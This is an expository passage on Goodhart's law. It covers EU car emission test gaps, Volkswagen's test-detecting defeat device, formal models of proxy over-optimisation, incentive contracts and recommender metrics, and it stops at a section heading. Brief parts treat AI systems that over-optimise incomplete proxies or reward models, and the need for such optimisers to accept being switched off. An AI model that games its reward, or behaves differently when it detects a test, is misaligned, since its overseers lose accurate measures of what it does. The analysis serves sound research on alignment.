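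Between 2001 and 2014, average official emissions of new cars fell by 47 g/km, from 170 to 123. Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 16 g/km, from 184 to 168, so about two thirds of the official reduction did not occur on the road. Lowering the official figure still helped, so this was not a proxy failure in the strict sense.

### A better test

From September 2017 the EU phased in the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The test lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 kilometres, with higher speeds, harder acceleration and less time stationary than the earlier test. It also has stricter rules for preparing the car and taking measurements, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

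Cars registered in 2018 allow a direct comparison, because some had official figures from the old test (NEDC) and others from the new one (WLTP). The gap between official and on-road figures was 30 per cent under the old test and 8 per cent under the new one. Redesigning the test removed most of the error almost at once by raising the official figures, but raising those figures does not reduce the fuel a car burns.

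The gap then probably began to grow again under the WLTP, but much more slowly than it had under the NEDC. Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), in an earlier edition of *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, reported a rise from 7.7 per cent in 2018 to 14.1 per cent in 2022. The 2026 edition, using data from the same website, puts the gap at only 11 to 12 per cent for 2021 to 2023 and finds that it levelled off in 2024. Its figures are lower partly because it assumes slightly less CO2 per litre of fuel, which by itself reduces the gap by two or three percentage points. Using fuel-card data from the Netherlands, the Dutch research institute TNO (2025) found instead that the gap for petrol and diesel cars shrank until 2022 and has grown since.

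### Readings from on-board meters

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers collect the readings, for example when a car comes in for repairs, and national authorities have added readings from inspections since 2023. The newest release from the European Environment Agency (EEA) covers about 9 million cars registered between 2021 and 2024.

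T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, used this release in its September 2026 analysis, *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 g/km on the road, against an official average of 24 g/km. Conventional cars emitted 169 g/km on the road, so the plug-ins emitted only 14 per cent less.

Díaz and colleagues give the gap for each type of car in the previous release, which covers about 8 million cars.

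| Registered in | Petrol | Diesel | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19.4% | 18.5% | 401% |
| 2022 | 18.2% | 18.5% | 323% |
| 2021 | 17.8% | 17.5% | 265% |

These gaps for petrol and diesel cars are larger than those from Spritmonitor.de, probably because the meters also cover company cars. Employers usually pay for the fuel in company cars, so the drivers have less reason to save it.

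Early releases of the meter data need some caution. The European Commission's first report on the meters, in March 2024, gave a gap of 23.7 per cent for petrol cars registered in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. With more cars in the sample and an adjustment for sales, Díaz and colleagues estimated the gap for the same registration year at 17.8 per cent. They suspect that expensive models are more likely to send data early. T&E found that plug-ins registered in 2024 emitted 5 per cent more on the road than those registered in 2023, while their official emissions were 15 per cent lower. The rise on the road could be partly due to which cars sent data first.

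From 2018 to 2023, the official emissions of all new cars fell by 28 per cent, while their emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16 per cent and the road figure by 1 per cent, so almost all of the improvement on the road came from people buying battery-electric cars. Manufacturers had gained most from the choice of test conditions under the old test, but under the new one the largest gap between official and road emissions was in plug-in hybrids.

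### The assumed share of electric driving

A plug-in hybrid runs mainly on its battery until the charge is low and then on its engine. The laboratory measures both modes, but it cannot measure how often the owner will plug the car in. The regulation therefore assumes a share of electric driving, called the *utility factor*. If *u* is that share, the official figure is

*u* × (emissions in battery mode) + (1 − *u*) × (emissions in engine mode).

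A car might emit nothing on its battery and 160 g/km on petrol, and cover 80 kilometres in the test before the battery runs down. The original rule assumed that such a car would do about 86 per cent of its driving on electricity, so its official figure would be 0.14 × 160, or about 22 g/km.

The regulation calculates *u* from the car's battery range divided by a reference distance. A revision that took effect for new models in 2025 raised the reference distance from 800 to 2,200 kilometres, and a second revision would raise it to 4,260. Under the first revision, a car with a range of 80 kilometres gets the same *u* that the original rule gave a car with a range of 29 kilometres. Under the second, it would get the *u* that the original rule gave a car with a range of 15 kilometres.

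| Assumption | Electric share | Official CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 86% | 22 g/km |
| 2025 revision | 59% | 66 g/km |
| Second revision | 38% | 99 g/km |
| Average share observed on the road | 27% | 117 g/km |

The observed share comes from T&E's report *Smoke screen* (Navas Gohlke and Gimbert, 2025), which compares it with an assumed average of about 84 per cent. Real plug-ins emit even more than the figure in the last row, partly because the engine often starts during supposedly electric driving.

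A manufacturer can lower its official emissions without manipulating a test by adding a plug and a battery to a heavy car. The official figure falls whether or not the owner ever plugs the car in. Each such car also reduces the number of battery-electric cars the manufacturer has to sell to meet its target. If customers bought plug-in hybrids instead of battery-electric cars, the fleet could emit more on the road than it otherwise would have, even though its official average was lower. The meter readings cannot establish whether this happened, because they do not show what the owners would have bought instead.

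The second revision was due to apply to new models from 29 November 2026. One day earlier, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 rule until 2030 for plug-ins with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Its stated reason was "to maintain continuity and consistency", as Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. From 2030, the Commission would regularly update the assumption using real driving data. National representatives are due to vote on 8 December.

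In the example, the freeze lowers each car's official emissions by 33 g/km compared with the second revision. If these plug-ins made up a tenth of a manufacturer's sales, its fleet average would be 3.3 g/km lower. A manufacturer that sold a million cars a year and was over its target would save more than €300 million in penalties. Cars with a long electric range may do more of their driving on electricity than the average plug-in, but the formula already gives them a higher electric share because of their range, which weakens the case for treating them more gently.

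### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen went much further than choosing favourable tyres and installed software in its diesel cars that detected the laboratory test and changed how the engine ran. The software affected emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and are subject to a legal limit for each car.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, drove three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for NOx, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit in similar conditions, so traffic and hills were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high emissions. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers tested them on rollers.

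The researchers published their results in 2014, and Californian and federal regulators began asking questions. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but new tests showed the problem remained. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

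The software detected tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. In a laboratory test, the wheels turn but nobody steers, and the car follows a published sequence of speeds. Regulators had fixed the sequence so that laboratories could repeat it, which also made it easy for the software to recognise.

Volkswagen's test-detecting software is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart. The cars that manufacturers prepared for the CO2 tests really did use less fuel under test conditions, whereas Volkswagen's cars could control their NOx emissions but stopped doing so outside the laboratory. A longer or faster test cycle would not have helped, because Volkswagen could have programmed the software to recognise that cycle too.

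### What measuring on the road changed

The EU was already preparing on-road tests for NOx when the scandal broke, and it made them compulsory for new models from September 2017. A car now has to meet a limit on public roads, with measuring equipment attached, as well as in the laboratory. The European Court of Auditors concluded that these tests had significantly reduced NOx emissions from diesel cars. It also found that the reduction could have been greater, because the EU adopted a temporary road limit of 168 mg/km instead of the 128 mg/km first proposed, compared with a laboratory limit of 80 mg/km.

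The EEA (2016) told the European Parliament that emissions specialists had understood the general reasons for the difference between test and road emissions "from early on", but this knowledge had not been enough to solve the problem. NOx emissions fell once manufacturers could not sell a car that failed a road test.

The CO2 meters give regulators far more information than the NOx tests do, because they record years of ordinary driving in millions of cars. So far, however, manufacturers' targets still depend on the laboratory figure, and the plug-in gap has widened every year since the readings began. The meters gave the EU the evidence to revise the utility factor. According to T&E figures reported by EVMagz, the two planned revisions together would have reduced the plug-in gap to about 18 per cent, roughly that of a petrol car. Regulators could now observe emissions on the road, but whether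 manufacturers had a reason to reduce them still depended on a political decision about the formula.

Experience with the WLTP supports the same conclusion. The EU improved the laboratory test by adopting the WLTP before it had any meter readings, and the gap for conventional cars fell by about three quarters. Meter readings show where the laboratory figure is wrong, but a manufacturer responds only when the correction changes the figure used to set its penalties.

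EU law requires the Commission to assess such a correction in 2026, for possible use from 2030. The ICCT proposes lowering a manufacturer's target when its gap grows, and thinks this could begin in 2027. Suppose a manufacturer has a target of 93.6 g/km and its gap rises from 18 to 21 per cent. Its target would fall to

93.6 × 1.18 / 1.21 = 91.3 g/km,

which keeps the permitted emissions on the road the same. The 18 per cent that was there at the start would remain.

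Using the readings directly would also bring back the problem of deciding whom to credit. Two manufacturers could sell identical plug-ins, and the one with more company-car customers would look worse because those drivers have less reason to charge. Manufacturers can influence this somewhat by offering faster charging or a stronger electric motor, but they can't make drivers plug in.

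## When improving a proxy makes the real outcome worse

Lowering the official emissions of European cars reduced their emissions on the road a little, whereas the Riazan meat campaign left less meat for later years. Several mathematical models show what must be true for a higher score to go with a worse outcome.

### Selection under noise

Suppose an engineer can score many designs but cannot observe how well each would work in use. Put scores and outcomes on a standard scale, so that both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. A design with the score *u* then has an expected outcome of

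*r* × *u*.

If *r* is 0.8 and the engineer tests 1,000 designs, the highest score will be about 3.24 on average, and that design will have an expected outcome of about 2.59. This is lower than its score but still better than the expected outcome of 0 for a design picked at random. Testing more designs improves the expected outcome further. With a million designs, the highest-scoring one scores about 4.86 on average and has an expected outcome of about 3.89.

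In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth looked for a simple model in which optimising an almost-right measure gives worse results than not optimising at all. He found that random error of roughly constant size is not enough to cause this.

Wentworth's model is a nail factory judged by the number of nails it makes, although the value of its output also depends on their size and strength. Adding machines changes only the number, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. It is a poor guide to choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails but smaller ones.

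Improving a poor proxy, such as the number of nails a factory makes, doesn't always do harm at first. If the factory chose its mould at random, its nails might be too big to use, and a smaller mould would produce more nails of a more useful size. But real factories rarely start from a random point. Managers have usually already made the changes that improve one thing without worsening another, because nobody objects to them. Any further increase in number then has to worsen the nails' size or strength. A factory that makes too few nails because of perfectionism can still benefit from making more, until the extra nails are worth less than the lost quality.

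### Scarce resources and omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of such trade-offs. In it, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a lower limit. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

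Their first theorem is that once the machine finally settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lower limit. If one of them were higher, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. The outcome is *x* + *y*, but only *x* is easy to measure, so *x* is the proxy. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

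2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best feasible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for an outcome of 6.64. The table shows a machine that starts with 3 of each and maximises *x*, reducing *y* only when it has to.

| Stage | *x* (proxy) | *y* | *x* + *y* (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| One unit of *y* given up | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
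| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

While there are spare resources, the proxy *x* and the outcome *y* rise together, which is why *x* looks like a good proxy. Once those resources run out, every gain in *x* reduces *y*, and each unit of *y* given up adds less to *x* than the one before. The first unit adds 0.42 units to *x*, and the last adds only 0.08.

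A machine that starts with 2 of each ends at the same point, but its outcome improves slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Stopping at *x* = 4 and *y* = 2 would have given an outcome of 6. So maximising the same proxy under the same constraint can make the outcome better or worse, depending on how good it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. The real outcome is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares may add up to at most 100. Dividing the resources equally gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Putting everything into any two gives them about 7.1 each, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, the total first rose, then levelled off and fell below its starting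 value, whichever two attributes the proxy included. Experiments with reward models have produced similar curves.

### When the proxy's maximum is worse than the start

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition, which they call compactness, under which the damage has no limit. The condition holds if, for every level of outcome, the states that are at least that good and achievable with the available resources form a bounded region. Moving far enough in any direction then either exhausts the resources or drops the outcome below that level. Under this condition, maximising any incomplete proxy pushes the outcome below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result holds for any algorithm that maximises the proxy.

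The condition typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute adds less to the outcome than the one before or uses more of the available resources. It fails in a case Neth describes, where the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the outcome is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. A unit of *y* uses as much of the limit as a unit of *x* and always adds twice as much to the outcome, so putting everything into *y* is best for the outcome too.

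One of Neth's two objections to compactness is that it is too weak to guarantee harm, because the theorem applies only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The machine that started with 2 of each feature satisfied compactness, but the outcome still improved because *y* could not go below zero.

The other objection is that compactness excludes too much. It cannot hold if there is a limit to how bad the outcome can get, but proxies fail in those cases too. Suppose we convert *x* + *y* to a scale from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function that preserves the order of the states. Maximising *x* still takes the machine from a good state to a worse one, but compactness no longer holds.

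Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state with the best possible outcome, at least one feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum. Since maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their minimum, it cannot lead to the best outcome. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then necessarily leads to a worse state than today's.

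In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has 3.32 units of *y*. With no *y*, the outcome can be at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if the outcome starts at 6 but not if it starts at 4.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it is the condition that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the status quo. But an engineer can often judge whether it holds without measuring anything. A bridge builder considering a bonus for cylinder strength can ask whether a bridge built with the strongest possible cylinders and no care for the slab would be worse than the bridges the firm builds now.

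Neth also considers when the losses are worth avoiding. Maximising the proxy instead of the true outcome loses 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, so finding out and maximising the true outcome is worthwhile if the resources needed are worth less than that. Compared with doing nothing, maximising the proxy loses 1.75 from the better start and gains 0.25 from the worse one. All these results describe where maximisation ends, not how soon the outcome begins to fall.

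A proxy can also produce a much worse outcome even when it includes everything that matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a machine that can stay in a useful intermediate state or move on to its goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the machine must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designer also gives a small reward for the intermediate state, staying there can earn more on average, so the machine never moves on. Similarly, a builder paid for each day the scaffolding is up would have a reason not to finish.

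*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any margin of error, however small, there is a catastrophic proxy within that margin. The proxy constructed in the proof is not a natural one, however, so the result doesn't show that small errors are usually catastrophic. According to the paper, most natural proxies within a tight margin are likely to be well aligned.

### Errors with heavy tails

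The engineer with 1,000 designs could trust the highest score because the errors followed a normal distribution, in which very large errors hardly ever occur. But if a technician occasionally misplaces a decimal point, the highest of 1,000 readings may well be one of those mistakes, and the design behind it is on average no better than the others. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not negligible.

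In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the outcome and *ξ* is an error independent of *G*. They keep only the candidates whose measure exceeds a threshold *m* and calculate how the outcome changes as *m* rises.

In one of their cases, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors follow a power law, so doubling the size of an error divides its probability by the same number, about 5.7 in the example they plot. To clear a bar of 2 on the proxy, the worst candidate needs an error of at least 2 and the best needs an error of at least 1, so the best is 5.7 times as likely to succeed. If the bar is 10, they need errors of at least 10 and 9, and the best is only 1.3 times as likely to succeed. As the bar rises further, good and bad candidates become almost equally likely to clear it.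 The expected outcome of those who clear the bar therefore rises at first, then falls back to the average for all candidates.

The ranking among the candidates that clear the bar is misleading too. If *β* is the exponent of the power law, a candidate with the outcome *g* that clears a high bar has an average measure of

*m* + (*m* − *g*) / (*β* − 2).

The second term is the average amount by which the candidate overshoots the bar. When errors follow a power law, this overshoot grows with the error needed to reach the bar, and worse candidates need larger errors. In the example, *β* is 3.5 and the bar is 10, so the worst candidates that reach the bar have an average score of 16.7, and the best have an average of 16.0. Among the finalists, a higher score therefore indicates a slightly worse outcome.

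This reversal does not occur when the errors have thinner tails. If the errors are exponential, candidates overshoot by the same average amount whatever their outcome, and the expected outcome levels off. If the errors are normal, candidates that need a larger error overshoot by less, so better candidates keep an advantage.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. In the power-law case, though, further selection is harmful only compared with stopping earlier. As long as the error is independent of the outcome, a better outcome never lowers a candidate's chance of being selected, so the selected candidates are never worse on average than candidates picked at random. This agrees with Wentworth's conclusion that noise alone does not make optimising worse than doing nothing.

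Heavy tails can still waste most of what selection could achieve. For small heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If *ρ* is the correlation between measure and outcome across all candidates, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share than

√(1/*ρ*² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about half the candidates, and with 0.99, about 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. At the engineer's correlation of 0.8, the formula means keeping 75 per cent of the candidates, whereas with normally distributed errors it was worth picking the best one in a million.

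The limit is unreliable because the outcome's tail matters too. In one example where both tails followed power laws, the formula gave a limit of one candidate in 256, but further selection became harmful only at about one in four million. If the outcome has a heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes more accurate among the top candidates, because an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme outcome.

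El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose preferences shift towards whatever the user has already seen. Their measure of the user's satisfaction underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction had an actual satisfaction of 986, whereas the best available version reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the version with the highest measured score can be far from the best even when the measure and the outcome have a correlation of 0.8.

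### When errors depend on the outcome

It is a strong assumption that a measure's errors are independent of the true outcome. A contractor who cuts corners on the slab may also take special care of the test cylinders, in which case the largest errors occur where the outcome is worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse outcomes have heavier-tailed errors. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the outcome, so simple checks of the measure would not reveal the problem. Yet as the minimum acceptable score rises, the expected outcome among cases that meet it falls without limit.

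In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examine two kinds of dependence between outcome and error. When the two are jointly normal and the outcome varies more than the error, dependence changes only how fast the expected outcome rises. They call this *benign* because selection continues to improve the outcome, even though the measure gradually stops distinguishing between the top candidates.

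In the other case, the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones tend to occur with the worst outcomes. The expected outcome then falls towards zero, its worst possible value, although a candidate picked at random would average 1. This is a proxy failure in the strict sense. Contrary to the usual effect of heavy tails, the outcome falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when the expected outcome goes to its minimum, so the independent power-law case is weak by their definition.

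| Error | Expected outcome as the bar rises | Majka and El-Mhamdi's term |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, and less variable than the outcome | Keeps rising | Benign |
| Exponential, independent, bounded outcome | Rises, then levels off | Weak |
| Power law, independent, bounded outcome | Rises, then returns to the average | Weak |
| Heavy-tailed, largest where the outcome is worst | Eventually falls to its minimum | Strong |

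### Dividing effort between measured and unmeasured work

An employer who cannot measure every part of a job can still choose how strongly to reward the parts that can be measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested, and preferred a fixed salary.

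Both sides can be right in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Let *B*₁ be the value of an extra hour of measured work, *B*₂ the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work, and *k* the number of hours of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces. If the measure is exact or the worker does not mind risk, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

*B*₁ − *k* *B*₂.

Suppose an hour of measured work is worth €30 but displaces half an hour of unmeasured work worth €40 an hour. The net gain is €10, so the best bonus is €10 for each measured hour rather than €30. If the unmeasured work is worth €80 an hour, each measured hour causes a net loss of €10, and any positive bonus does more harm than good. Noise in the measure reduces the best bonus further if the worker dislikes risk.

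The two kinds of work can also support each other. If pupils who read well are easier to teach other things, *k* is negative, and the bonus should be higher than €30. The dispute about teachers therefore depends largely on whether preparing pupils for the test takes time from other teaching or makes it easier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best bonus can be zero. In their model, a homeowner wants a contractor to finish on time and pay attention to detail, but only timeliness is easy to measure. A job done without any attention to detail is worth nothing, and the contractor doesn't mind how the working day is divided. On a fixed wage, the contractor will divide the time as the homeowner asks. With even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends all the time on speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if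 the contractor is indifferent to risk.

Home remodelling contracts rarely include bonuses for finishing on time, while commercial building contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to commercial clients being better able to specify and check quality. They acknowledge that it could also be because homeowners often change the design midway, which makes a deadline hard to enforce.

They find a similar pattern in fast food. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant bears the loss in its value, but a hired manager does not, so strongly rewarding the manager for this month's sales would be riskier for the company. The Soviet director who lost a large bonus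 for missing the plan by one percentage point was a hired manager with this kind of strong reward.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. A measure is distorted when the actions that raise it differ from those that raise the outcome, and risky when it is affected by influences outside the worker's control. A count of telephone calls is low-risk but distorted, while a large firm's profit is much closer to what its owners want but barely reflects one employee's work.

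Suppose an hour of better mixing and an hour of pampering the cylinders raise the bridge contractor's test result equally, but only mixing improves the bridge. Suppose also that both kinds of work get harder at the same rate as the contractor does more of them. A bonus equal to the full value of the mixing would then lead the contractor to spend as much effort on pampering as on mixing. In the simplest version of the model, where the cost of each kind of effort rises with its square, paying for the useless effort would use up the client's entire gain. A bonus half as large gives the best result, but it still secures only half the net benefit of an undistorted measure.

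### What the remedies require

Weaker incentives are effective only if people do some useful work without any incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that their contractor will work up to a point for a fixed wage. A learning algorithm, however, does not improve at all without a training signal.

They also suggest having one employee do the tasks that are easy to measure, with a strong bonus, and another do the rest for a fixed wage. This removes the temptation to neglect unmeasured work, but it only works if the tasks can be separated. A school might teach basic skills and creative thinking in different lessons, but a builder cannot easily leave attention to detail to a colleague.

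Another remedy, recommended by Neth, is to maximise a proxy until the outcome starts to get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This does not require measuring the outcome precisely, but somebody has to know whether it is rising or falling. The damage may appear late, as with rust in a bridge, or the outcome may fall for unrelated reasons. If the optimiser is an AI system, it must also let people switch it off.

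Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, because nobody can write down the true goal or, therefore, measure the tail of the error. They conclude that developers need a fixed limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early with a safety margin or restricting what the model can represent. Their argument for caution is sound, but they also call the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for such systems. The theorems do not establish this, because they cover only particular distributions, and being unable to measure the tail is not evidence that it is heavy.

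A designer can also limit what the machine may change during the search. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy values the included attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the outcome. In Neth's example, a machine that starts with 3 of each feature and has to keep *y* at 3 stops at *x* = 3.58. The outcome is then 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. But the designer has to protect many attributes, including some that nobody has thought of or can measure.

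Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider changing the proxy along the way. At each step, the designer rewards the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use. A planner who starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 4 would reward *x*, which takes far fewer resources to increase, and stop when increasing either feature takes the same amount. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. If it might destroy a great deal of *y* for a tiny gain in *x*, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Neth adds that the designer has to know what every attribute is worth at every step, and would then have little need for a proxy.

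Adding measures is often more practical. If the engineer with 1,000 designs averages four independent tests, each with a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, the average has a correlation of about 0.94, and the expected outcome of the winning design rises from 2.59 to about 3.03. Averaging is less effective against heavy-tailed errors, because a single misplaced decimal point can still dominate the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to robust statistics, which includes methods for combining measures while limiting the influence of extreme errors. Taking the median is a simple example.

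El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if each test is expensive, the evaluator could choose one at random without announcing which. Anyone trying to raise the expected score would then have to do reasonably well on all of them. But this works only if the tests have different weaknesses. Four tests on the same concrete cylinder reduce measurement error, but none shows whether the builders kept the slab damp.

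## A recommendation system's measures, from prediction error to retention

A recommendation system chooses which films, songs or posts to show each user. The company wants those choices to increase its value over many years, but its engineers have to decide this month whether a new version is better than the old one. In *Optimizing things*, the software engineer Erik Bernhardsson describes the measures they use as a chain of proxies from the company's value down to a model's prediction error.

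The lowest measure in the chain is squared error. Users rate films from one to five stars, the model predicts those ratings, and a training algorithm reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Engineers can recalculate it on stored ratings each time they retrain the model. The next measure up is a blind comparison, in which people judge recommendations from two algorithms without knowing which is which. These people are not real users, so the result is slightly biased, but they often explain problems, such as one algorithm doing badly with popular films.

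In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns real users to one of two versions and compares what they do. Bernhardsson estimates that two weeks of testing yield roughly one bit of information at best, which is which version won. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If the engineers were already 90 per cent sure the new version would win, the test would yield only about 0.47 bits on average. Companies compensate by running many tests at once. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year.

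Retention, the share of users who stay, is much harder to test. At Netflix, where members pay by the month, A/B tests typically ran for two to six months, according to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*. If half of the members stay, the company needs about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is then

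√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000,000) = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percentage points, so a difference of 0.1 points is only two standard errors. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many members.

| Measure | Time for one result | Main cost | What engineers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Time to retrain the model | Computing | A score for every version |
| Blind comparison | Usually much less than an A/B test | Testers' time | Which version people prefer, and often why |
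| A/B test on engagement | About two weeks | Some users get a worse version | About one bit |
| Retention | Two to six months | Millions of members per group | About one bit, if the effect is large enough |
| Company value | Years | Nobody can repeat the experiment | Almost nothing about a single change |

The most frequent decisions use prediction error, the measure furthest from the goal. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe scoring perhaps 100 versions of one ranking algorithm on stored data, while an A/B test typically included 5 to 10. The training algorithm had already made a very large number of small adjustments to each version using only prediction error.

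### How the links combine

Consider a chain with three links, from prediction accuracy to engagement, from engagement to retention, and from retention to company value. Put every measure on a standard scale and suppose that, across the versions engineers might try, each has a correlation of 0.8 with the measure above it. Each measure then equals

0.8 × (the measure above) + error,

where the error has a standard deviation of 0.6. If each error is unrelated to everything higher up, substituting one equation into the next shows that the correlations multiply. Accuracy then has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, with company value. As with a single proxy, the expected outcome is the score times the correlation. The most accurate of 1,000 versions scores about 3.24, so its expected value to the company is only 1.66.

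Correlations do not multiply this way if the errors are related. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.8 corresponds to 36.9 degrees. If all three links turn in the same direction, the angles add up to 110.6 degrees, which gives an overall correlation of −0.35. If the turns cancel out, the overall correlation can be as high as 1. Knowing that every link is 0.8 is therefore not enough to tell whether improving the lowest measure helps or harms.

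For example, suppose versions of an algorithm differ in two unrelated ways: the quality of the films they recommend and how sensational those films are. Only quality adds to the company's value, but sensational films raise every measure below company value, and quality counts for less in each measure than in the one above it.

| Measure | Weight on quality | Weight on sensational content |
|---|---|---|
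| Company value | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retention | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Prediction accuracy | −0.35 | 0.94 |

Each pair of neighbouring rows has a correlation of 0.8, calculated by multiplying their corresponding weights and adding the products. An engineer who checked each link separately would find nothing wrong, but the most accurate of 1,000 versions would have an expected value of −1.14, worse than a version picked at random.

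For two links with correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂, the lowest possible overall correlation is

*r*₁*r*₂ − √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

When both links are positive, this is above zero only if *r*₁² + *r*₂² is greater than 1. Two equal links must each exceed 0.71 to guarantee a positive result. Three equal links must each exceed 0.87, because their angles must total less than 90 degrees.

Under the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, if C depends on A only through B, then C cannot contain more information about A than B does. In the chain with unrelated errors and normal distributions, retention carries 0.74 bits of information about company value, engagement 0.38 and accuracy 0.22. No statistical treatment of the accuracy figures alone can recover the information lost along the chain.

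The condition is strict, and real measures can easily violate it. Engineers calculate accuracy from stored ratings, not from A/B test results, so it may contain information about the goal that the test results lack. In the example with sensational films, accuracy is more closely related to company value than engagement is (−0.35 against 0.28), but higher accuracy goes with lower value. The inequality concerns only the amount of information, so engineers could not use it to detect that the relationship is negative.

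Estimating the links is difficult too. As Sigerson and colleagues point out, people with a lot of free time tend to click more and stay longer, so a change that produces more clicks won't necessarily make anyone stay. They cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at the internet radio service Pandora, in which estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

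Randomised experiments can also make the link between engagement and retention look stronger than it is. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its engagement and its retention will be higher. Sigerson and colleagues note that the two measures would move together even in fake experiments where everyone received the same version. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment randomly into two halves and measure engagement in one and retention in the other, so that the same chance difference cannot raise both.

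### The Netflix Prize

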